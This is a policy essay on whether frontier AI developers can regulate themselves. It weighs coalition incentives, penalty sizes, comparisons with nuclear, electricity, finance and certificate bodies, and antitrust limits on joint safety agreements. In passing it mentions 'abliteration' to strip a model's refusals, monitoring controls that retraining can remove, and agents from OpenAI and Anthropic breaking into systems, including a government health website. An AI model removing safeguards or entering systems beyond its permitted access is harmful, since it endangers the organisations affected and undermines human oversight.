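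Signing did not commit a company to any particular limit, because the call sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and BetaKit reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. It is hard to tell why Google and Meta didn't sign, since signing would have required little of them. They may have objected to the principle of oversight by national authorities, which the call endorses. The American government didn't sign either, though its Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

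### Three kinds of outsider

**Companies that decline.** Meta opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" when Amodei called for slower AI development in September, ETV Bharat reported, but xAI belongs to neither the FMF nor the SAFA working group. In the example, a developer does best by supporting its rivals' restraint without joining them. The example doesn't prove that this is xAI's motive, and the three companies may not have invited xAI.

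Outsiders in the example benefit from the members' efforts but don't take their customers. Suppose each outsider also takes 1 unit of sales from every member. Three members would then each lose 1 unit, so their coalition would not form. Four would each gain 4 units, and none would leave because the remaining three would stop cooperating. Competition from outsiders can therefore raise the number of developers a body needs before its members benefit from strict rules. If the three companies planning SAFA faced similar pressure, they might need Meta, Microsoft or xAI as well.

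Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The developers can't withdraw copies that people already have, and users can remove the safeguards. In the Paris call, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They also endorse the benefits of open-weight development, but they don't explain how to keep those benefits while reducing the danger.

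Rules that depend on a few large companies work poorly in AI. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control models while people use them, and found that the basic technology for 15 was already in commercial use. But these ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates, and further training can remove the controls inside a model. A cloud provider's checks also don't reach someone who runs the model on their own computer.

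If the danger is deliberate misuse, one outsider can undo the members' work, just as one DNA maker that doesn't screen its orders can undo the screening done by others. Suppose that safety efforts cost each developer 10 units and bring each one 24 if all six make them, but nothing otherwise. With all six in the coalition, each nets 14, and none would leave because the whole benefit would disappear. But if one developer refuses to join on any terms, the other five would each spend 10 units and get no benefit.

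Members can still gain some time. If open-weight developers take six months to match a dangerous capability, the members' safeguards give everyone else six months to prepare. That may be long enough to repair vulnerable software but is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Members also disagree about open weights. In July 2026, OpenAI, Google and nearly every other large AI company signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei agreed that open-weight models widen access and strengthen competition. A rule restricting open-weight models could therefore divide the companies planning SAFA before it affected any outsider.

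An American self-regulatory body would struggle to include Chinese companies even if they wanted to join. FMF members already share information to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, as Hindustan Times reported in April, and they could hardly share it with those developers too. China's government didn't sign the Paris call, so that agreement doesn't yet offer another way to include Chinese companies. The stronger Chinese models become, the more an American developer risks by waiting, even if all its American rivals wait too.

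### When members write rules for their rivals

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, thinks members may also cause problems for outsiders. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, he accused the largest Silicon Valley developers of using fear to win exemptions from competition rules so that they could dictate terms to everyone else. He called the arrangement "a cartel by any other name". Gomez accepts that AI needs safety rules, but objects to a few companies writing them.

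Gomez compares the plan to the history of credit ratings. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, so it gave three agencies official status. By Gomez's account, it never published criteria for how others could qualify, and there were still only three 25 years later. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave their highest rating to the risky mortgage investments behind the financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, which sought an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for manufacturers to give up control over who sold and repaired them.

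The credit agencies' advantage came from the regulator, because financial firms needed official ratings to satisfy its rules. SAFA would have no such power under the plan reported in September. It could gain some if governments or large customers began to refuse models that it hadn't approved. The same pressure would stop members from leaving and make it harder for smaller rivals to stay out.

A small developer has fewer customers to protect, so it might gain only 1 unit from its own effort instead of 4. If the effort still cost it 10 units, joining would leave it 9 units worse off. Suppose customers now avoid outsiders, so that each outsider loses 7 units of sales. The large developers would stay in, because they would gain only 6 units by leaving. The small one would stay out and lose the 7 units, and its models would be no safer than before.

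Outside evaluation could burden small developers far more than large ones. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a critical opinion article. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.02% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in July. For Cohere, it would be 1% of the roughly $20 billion at which a merger agreement values the company together with the German developer Aleph Alpha. If a rule required every developer to buy evaluation on that scale, the cost relative to valuation would be about 50 times as high for Cohere. But evaluation needn't cost every developer the same, and a less capable model should need less of it.

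Aicentral argues that companies that set safety thresholds could also gain influence over when a rival's model reaches the market. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports that Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has made a similar accusation of "cartel-like policy". These claims don't settle whether such conduct would break the law.

The word "cartel" fits only part of the complaint. In d'Aspremont's model, a cartel that limits its own members' sales helps the companies outside it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed only their own models, Cohere would have more time to catch up. Cohere would suffer if the rules also applied to its models, or if customers required it to follow them. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside SAFA's first round of evaluations, but could fall under its standards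 later if their models became capable enough. Most of the burden would therefore fall on the founders at first. But SAFA would decide which models were capable enough to need evaluation, and its founders could influence that decision.

Gomez's argument could still be right, but Cohere has a commercial interest in the dispute because it benefits when customers distrust its larger rivals. It sells models that customers can run on their own systems, beyond the control of an American supplier. After the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Cohere received a "huge number" of enquiries from companies and governments, its chief AI officer said in Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026).

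The founders' public statements address Gomez's point only indirectly. In an essay published the day before Gomez's post, Amodei acknowledged that competition law might block cooperation and suggested that the government mediate safety discussions between developers, or at least allow them through a limited exemption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he would welcome common federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Both statements appear in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دعوى قضائية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بإبرام اتفاق غير قانوني*, which draws on an Associated Press report. The two men explain why developers should cooperate and how soon, but don't propose giving smaller companies a say in the rules.

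Amodei also argued that regulation of all American frontier developers would work best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". This would prevent free riding among those companies. But if the largest companies wrote the rules and the government then adopted them, smaller American developers would have a reason to share Gomez's concern.

Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto on 15 September that he wants the public and government to find solutions in consultation with industry. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he also praised President Trump's opposition to self-regulation. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Its signatories promise to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word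 "recognized" would allow companies to write a standard if a government then approved it, so Cohere and its larger rivals could sign the call without agreeing on who should write the rules.

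## Does a self-regulatory body need the state behind it?

State backing is any government support that gives a private body power over its members. One example is government approval of a standard that companies have written, which the Paris call allows. A government can also authorize the body to enforce binding rules, threaten to regulate the industry directly if the body achieves too little, or reward companies that join.

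### How large must a penalty be?

A company that cares only about money will keep a rule if

*q* × *F* ≥ *G*,

where *q* is the chance that someone detects a breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by cheating. Suppose that skipping a safety test would bring a developer $50 million. The penalty it must expect depends on how good the inspectors are.

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters a $50 million gain |
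|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million |
| 30% | $167 million |
| 60% | $83 million |
| 90% | $56 million |

A penalty of $167 million is more than 50 times the Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue in 2025. A member can resign instead of paying, so a body without legal powers can't take more from a company than membership is worth to that company. If membership is worth $20 million and the chance of detection is 30%, the body can deter only cheating that brings in $6 million or less. Even if it caught every breach, it could not deter cheating that brings in more than $20 million.

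Delegated authority removes this limit when leaving the body would put a company out of business. Rewards for members also discourage leaving, though usually much less.

The condition leaves out people's other motives. An executive may fear public disgrace more than a fine on the company, in which case a smaller penalty would be enough. A penalty also can't deter a breach that nobody intended, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, though it may make a company run its tests more carefully.

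### Threats and rewards

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that the public must bear the cost of organising and campaigning to get a new law. Companies can prevent the campaign by doing enough voluntarily. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 units to the public and a successful campaign would cost 4. Companies then need to offer voluntary protection worth 6, because the public would gain nothing more by campaigning. They would need to offer 9 if a campaign cost only 1, but just 1 if it cost 9.

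Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases when membership rose. But conservation groups can also organise boycotts or embarrass a company over a local plant, so fear of new laws may not explain the whole effect.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found a similar pattern in European environmental policy, where the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves. But Meyer found an exception in intermodal transport, in which goods travel in containers that move between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission's threat to legislate didn't have the effect the theory predicted, even though it was very credible and public bodies had an unusual amount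 of control over the private negotiations.

A threat against a whole industry also does little to stop one company from cheating. Suppose a new law would cost each of five developers $100 million, and one of them can gain $50 million by cheating, which makes the law 10 percentage points more likely. Cheating adds only $10 million to that developer's expected losses, so it still profits. It also adds $40 million to the combined expected losses of its four rivals, who would like to stop it, but the threat gives them no way to do so. The threat gives companies a reason to found a self-regulatory body, but the body needs its own penalties to deter cheating.

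In the United States, developers have had fairly weak reason even to found a body. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has repeatedly said it doesn't want a licensing system for AI. If Maxwell and colleagues are right, developers facing such a government can put off regulation with modest promises.

Rewards are easier to arrange. Innes and Sam (2008) list several reasons why a company might join a voluntary pollution scheme, including the hope that environmental officials will inspect it less often. This reward costs a government little, but it lowers the chance of catching a member that cheats. If that chance fell from 30% to 10%, the penalty in the example would have to triple. Fewer public inspections therefore make sense only if the body's own inspections make up the difference. Innes and Sam also mention that companies may volunteer in the hope of bringing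 about stricter standards that raise their rivals' costs, a motive that would worry smaller developers.

### How nuclear plants inspect one another

American nuclear utilities built a demanding self-regulatory body without authority delegated by the state. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, as President Carter's panel had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all the utilities, a position that the title of Rees's standard history, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes well.

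INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. When a presidential commission studied the institute after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the results to the utility's chief executive in person. It also shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so a chief executive with a bad rating has to face the people whose companies his plant endangers.

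The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how far this pressure could go. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history in a letter to a board member of its operator, Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter for the company to the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave it the lowest rating. Pate wrote that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". In 1986 he sent a team to check on progress, wrote again and met the chief executive privately. That October, the plant's rating rose by one step, to 4.

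The NRC was also pressing the company. It published similar criticisms in June 1986, imposed a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors, and sent its chairman to speak to the chief executive. These steps were not enough, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

The reports came from engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. They went to the NRC after complaining to the company's managers without success. In later interviews, witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO had seen for more than two years that the plant was poorly managed, but it took whistleblowers to expose the worst behaviour and a public regulator to stop it.

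INPO was still useful after the shutdown. In August 1987, it warned a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without producing lasting change, because the approach at headquarters had not changed. The NRC also rejected the company's argument that the trouble was confined to the plant. In September, INPO again gave the plant the lowest rating.

But Philadelphia Electric at first refused to let INPO read the material from its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted in a long telephone call. In his January letter, he asked the company to send copies to the whole board, the plant's co-owners, the insurer and the NRC. By the end of that month, the company had promised to act on his recommendations and had hired 29 people from outside. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, then asked the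 NRC's commissioners to approve action against both the company and individual operators.

Peach Bottom's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required access to INPO's reports as a condition of coverage, and Philadelphia Electric agreed to this in November 1984. An insurer that reads inspection reports can charge a badly run plant more or refuse to cover it. But the insurer had access throughout the years of Peach Bottom's decline, so that access can't have been enough to prevent the decline.

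At Peach Bottom, INPO better understood how the company was failing, while the NRC could stop it from producing electricity. The two still work together, and jointly prepared the NRC's 2026 report on nuclear safety, *The United States of America Tenth National Report*.

### What an AI version of INPO would lack

The presidential commission considered a version of INPO for the oil industry for two reasons, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Both industries depend entirely on government permission to operate, and in both, a public agency could never match the companies' technical knowledge. The reason about technical knowledge also applies to frontier AI, but the one about permission mostly doesn't, because an American developer doesn't need a licence to train a model.

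The government can still take a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But it acted within a day, and not because Anthropic had failed an inspection it knew was coming. Doing well in a private body's evaluations can reduce a developer's risk of such a sudden order only if officials pay attention to the results. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, INPO's warnings and the NRC's complaints pointed the plant's operator towards the same improvements.

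Nuclear utilities in 1979 also mostly had local monopolies, so a utility could show a neighbour how it trained its operators without losing customers. An AI developer that explains its methods to a rival may help that rival win the next contract. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that could demand to see their evaluations. They could create one, but it would have to price accidents of a kind that has never happened.

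### When electricity rules became law

American electricity companies relied on voluntary rules for much longer than nuclear utilities operated without INPO. They set up the North American Electric Reliability Council in 1968, after a 1965 blackout cut power to much of the north-eastern United States. The council wrote rules for keeping the grid stable, and the companies followed them because those sharing a grid could harm one another.

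This arrangement weakened in the 1990s, when new laws made electricity companies compete. A company that spent money on reliability now risked losing business to one that didn't. The council came to support binding rules, but Congress didn't pass them.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, starting a series of failures that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint U.S.-Canadian task force found that companies had broken several of the North American Electric Reliability Council's voluntary rules, and recommended making the rules compulsory. Congress did so in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose the council, since renamed a corporation, to write and enforce the rules under its supervision, and the first became binding in 2007.

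The law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A six-month violation could cost a company more than the $167 million needed in the earlier example.

State backing strengthened the private body without replacing it, because the body kept its expertise and gained the power to punish. But that power helps only where the body has written a binding rule. After a cold spell in Texas in 2011, the corporation and its federal supervisor recommended protecting power plants against freezing, but left the decision to the plants' owners. Many plants froze in February 2021, and millions of people lost power. Binding cold-weather rules followed, starting in 2023.

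Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants AI regulation to become binding too. Commenting on a plan by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body like FINRA, he accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, Kahn reports. The electricity industry had no such roadmap, and Congress acted only after a disaster.

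### FINRA's powers and its critics

Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members.

It is less clear whether FINRA uses these powers firmly enough. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules properly. Suppose full compliance would cost a brokerage $10 million a year, and without it the brokerage has a 30% chance each year of a $15 million fine. The expected fine is $4.5 million a year, so breaking the rules saves the brokerage an average of $5.5 million a year.

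Kahn also describes an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with brokerages. FINRA's rule also gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by reducing its staff, which could explain why some of these firms weren't labelled. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he used to run the department he criticised.

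Compulsory membership makes it possible to punish a member, but the people running the body may still not want to, particularly if its members pay for it.

A government can also give legal force to weak rules. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the Interior Department had turned safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobbyist, into regulations. An industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards were increasingly the "lowest common denominator", meaning that almost any company could already meet them. The institute also resisted a requirement for every company to have a full safety management system. The government announced such a requirement only after the 2010 spill, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach.

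From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation. The institute's standards were only one part of those differences, but they would have done less damage if the government had checked them before adopting them.

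### Which agency could supervise an AI body?

Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an AI standards body under the SEC. In describing this plan, Kahn wrongly says that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to give powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association, which regulates companies that trade futures and similar contracts, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the electricity corporation.

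The mistake makes the SEC look like the only choice, when Congress could pick an agency that knows more about computing or national security. Congress would probably have to pass a new law even to use the SEC, whose authority covers securities markets, not the testing of AI models.

The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private regulator. Courts have generally accepted private regulators when a public agency has the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An expelled brokerage might go out of business before a later review could help it. The ruling was preliminary and dealt mainly with expulsion, so FINRA could continue the rest of its work.

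An AI body with similar powers might run into the same problem when it most needed to act fast. If its inspectors found a dangerous model already on sale, an order to withdraw it immediately could ruin a small developer before any agency had looked at the evidence. Congress could reduce the problem by having officials on call to review urgent orders. A purely private club doesn't face this constitutional limit when it expels a member, because it isn't using the government's power. But its members also lose much less by being expelled.

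### Bodies that manage without a state

Some private bodies punish their members without help from a government. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), Lisa Bernstein describes how New York's diamond dealers settle disputes through their own club. If a dealer refuses to pay what the club's arbitrators decide he owes, the club can expel him and tell diamond clubs in other countries. Nobody in the trade will want to deal with him. His livelihood depends on being trusted with valuable stones, so exclusion is as serious for him as losing a licence.

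A more recent example comes from the web, where a site proves its identity with a digital certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. These companies and the makers of web browsers agree on common rules in a voluntary group, the CA/Browser Forum. In 2017, Google concluded that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates improperly, and announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. A certificate that Chrome doesn't trust is almost worthless, and Symantec sold its certificate business the same year. Browser makers could enforce the rules because certificate authorities need browsers to accept their certificates.

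In shipping, insurers help enforce standards. They generally won't cover a ship unless it has a certificate from a classification society, a private body that inspects ships. But the shipowner pays the society and can choose another one. Some owners used to switch to a more lenient society when theirs demanded expensive repairs, until the leading societies agreed on rules to stop it. Governments also rely on these societies for official inspections, so the arrangement isn't purely private.

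In each case, someone with control over the company's business had a reason to punish it. A cheated diamond dealer is a member of the same club, and a browser maker wants to protect its own users. But the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no dealings with the developer.

Large customers and cloud providers are the most likely substitutes for the state, since they could refuse models that had not passed a safety test. But the largest American cloud providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are also frontier developers or part-owners of one. Google could easily cut off Symantec because it had little to lose. If Microsoft refused to host OpenAI's models, it would be cutting off a company it partly owns. Insurers and large buyers outside the industry would be more independent, but they would need someone to tell them which models were safe.

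### What governments have offered or threatened

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission, published in July 2025, that gives developers one way to show they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the European developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

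Meta must still comply with the Act after refusing the code, so its refusal is very different from staying out of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. If the chance of detection were 30%, a fine of that size would be enough to deter a violation that gained the company €450 million.

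The code takes the place of a private body in setting and enforcing rules. The Frontier Model Forum still has a useful job, because its members need to work out how to test for the dangers the code describes. The Commission can reward signatories with simpler supervision, but it remains responsible for punishing them.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took the opposite approach. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety, and its early version offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would strengthen private bodies by giving developers a reason to join. It would also tempt developers to choose the most lenient certifier, as some shipowners did, so much would depend on whether the state was willing to withdraw its approval.

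AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with the state, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. An auditor that could lose its enrolment would have a reason to resist pressure from the developer paying it. This, too, would make private checks more trustworthy without putting officials in charge of them.

**Australia.** On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced that it would legislate compulsory safety and security protections for frontier AI companies operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

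- keep security controls throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond when the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate.

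Australia's plan would replace a private body's power to enforce rules, but perhaps not its technical work. The government hasn't yet decided what independent evaluation will involve, or how evaluators will get access to a company's models without exposing its secrets. A self-regulatory body could offer methods for both. The plan came out without a draft law, so at that point it was only a threat to regulate, though a more specific one than American developers have faced from the federal government.

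The plan could also affect how freely developers share warnings. A parliamentary committee advised the government to limit how officials could use information that companies disclose voluntarily. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement didn't mention such protection, though the government accepted a recommendation to explore it. If fear of punishment discourages sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum argues, such protection would help a private body, as long as it didn't also excuse the conduct a company had reported.

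No country's law applies to every developer. Kahn points out that an American requirement could cover foreign companies that want American customers, but it wouldn't stop another country from building a dangerous model for its own military.

**China.** The AI Industry Alliance of China has been close to the state from the start. Government ministries guided its creation in 2017, and a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plays a leading role in it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the alliance's safety commitments. These include setting up safety teams, testing their models for dangers and protecting data.

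These promises resemble the ones American companies made to the White House in 2023, and they have no published scale of penalties. The alliance may still have more influence over its members because it has close ties to ministries of the Chinese government, which can refuse to let a company offer a chatbot to the public. Those ties also make it hard to tell whether a Chinese developer that tests its models carefully is keeping a promise to its rivals or obeying its government.

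## What does competition law allow AI developers to agree?

Rival developers may break American competition law if they agree among themselves to delay their models, even though a developer that makes the same delay because a law requires it does not. A self-regulatory body without state backing therefore needs rules that its members can lawfully make and would keep.

### Two ways of judging an agreement

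Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because every contract limits what somebody can do, and a literal reading would forbid almost any business contract.

Courts treat some agreements as unreasonable in themselves, or illegal *per se*. The main examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff who proves that companies made such an agreement doesn't have to show that it harmed competition, and the court won't consider the companies' reasons for making it.

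Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by making products worse. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Both methods require an agreement, which needn't be written down. Rivals that watch one another and separately decide to do the same thing, as when one developer slows down after seeing another do so, have not made one. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) on this point.

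The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce US competition law, but state governments and private plaintiffs can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins gets three times its loss, plus legal costs, and can collect the whole amount from any one of the companies involved. If an unlawful slowdown cost customers $300 million, a single developer could owe $900 million.

### Two cases about safety

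The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Companies may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has decided to rely on competition.

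Developers that agreed to slow down would be arguing, much as the engineers did, that competition makes people rush and that rushing causes accidents. They would do better to argue that their agreement gives customers something they couldn't otherwise get, such as a reliable way to compare the safety of different models. The Court left room for that argument when it accepted that a profession's ethical rules can promote competition.

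*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private fire-safety association whose electrical code many state and local governments adopted as law. Indian Head wanted the code to allow plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390.

A jury found that the steel companies had restrained trade, even though they had followed the association's rules. The Supreme Court refused to give them the protection that lobbying a legislature receives, because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests in the result. Private safety standards can be lawful if experts judge products on their merits and the procedure keeps members with commercial interests from biasing the outcome. If a few large developers wrote a standard that excluded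 open-weight models, a court would want to know who had voted and on what evidence.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), discussing pricing software, notes that regulators therefore don't need to prove a formal agreement. A restrictive agreement is still lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission normally accepts a technical standard if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use it on fair terms and nobody has to follow it. A body that made its standard compulsory for members would lose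 that assurance and have to defend the standard based on its effects on competition.

### Five joint acts, from safest to riskiest

No court has ruled on any of these acts by AI developers, so the ranking relies on cases from other industries and on lawyers' opinions.

| What members agree to do | Legal risk in the US | What would increase the risk | How far it binds a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test methods | Low | Keeping the methods from rivals | Hardly at all |
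| Share vulnerabilities | Low | Including launch dates or prices | A little |
| Set common release thresholds | Medium | Requiring members to obey them | Somewhat |
| Refuse to deal with a company that breaks the rules | High | Controlling something it needs | Very strongly |
| Delay models together | Highest | Leaving the length to members | Strongly, if someone enforces it |

**Test methods.** Felstead thinks most joint testing would probably survive a legal challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would give the other access and promise not to keep the other's data. Like their 2025 exercise, the agreement would cover only models already on sale, so neither company would learn its rival's plans. Tests of unreleased models would be harder to defend legally.

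**Vulnerabilities.** Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an October 2026 legal analysis, distinguishes technical warnings from discussions of release timing, investment in training or the pace of innovation. A warning that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards carries less antitrust risk. A warning about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model is harder to classify, because it also gives rivals information about an upcoming product.

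Passing such information through a third party doesn't remove the risk. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos that had allegedly supplied room prices and occupancy figures to shared pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the judges gave weight to the allegation that the casinos knew their competitors also supplied non-public data. A self-regulatory body that collected members' launch plans could face a similar claim, even if members never spoke directly.

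**Release thresholds.** A body can publish a threshold and let each developer decide whether to follow it. If members promise to follow it, they are agreeing on what they will sell. A threshold can also restrict competition if members agree not to exceed it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers that agreed to test for exactly 30 days would raise the same objection, since none could attract customers by testing for 60.

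**Refusal to deal.** In the 1930s, American dress designers formed a guild whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their dresses. The guild ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke its rules. In 1941, the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was too, and objected that the guild had become an "extra-governmental agency". A private body that investigates and punishes AI developers could face the same objection.

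The Court was more lenient in 1985, when a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply shop. It did not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, since the cooperative might not control anything the shop needed to compete. By that reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a member, because a developer can sell models without belonging to it. An agreement by Google, Microsoft and Amazon to deny a developer computing power would be far riskier, although each company could usually refuse on its own.

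**Delay.** Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- Developers pause separately under public pressure. The risk is small because they have agreed to nothing.
- They sign a contract to pause whenever any member's model fails. A court could treat this as an illegal limit on output.
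- Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. The risk remains, because one company's failure still stops another's work.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it would not violate competition law.

Felstead sees an argument for applying the rule of reason to a shared auditor if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. Courts have allowed competitors to restrict one another when the product couldn't exist otherwise. Football clubs, for instance, have to agree on the size of the pitch. The comparison with AI is weak because developers already sell models without such an agreement.

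In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would have to agree to be helped. Felstead thinks such an arrangement could count as an agreement to restrict output.

### Why members might not punish a breach

The measures that would most hurt a member that breaks the rules are also the most likely to lead to a lawsuit, so the other members may be afraid to use them.

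Suppose again that skipping a test brings a developer $50 million and that the chance of detection is 30%. If the other members would respond by jointly cutting the developer off from their cloud services, costing it $200 million, its expected loss from cheating is $60 million, which is enough to deter it. But the developer could sue, and if it won, the members would owe it three times its loss, or $600 million. If enforcing the rule is worth $80 million to them, they will act only if they think their chance of losing the case is below about 13% (80 ÷ 600). If they think the chance is higher and the developer knows this, the threat is unlikely to deter it.

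If the members owed only the actual loss, they would act when that chance was below 40% (80 ÷ 200). Limiting damages can therefore make a private penalty more credible without giving the body new powers.

Members can't rely on the courts to enforce an illegal agreement. A developer that promised to delay a model but released it early could defend itself against a breach of contract claim by arguing that the promise was unlawful from the start.

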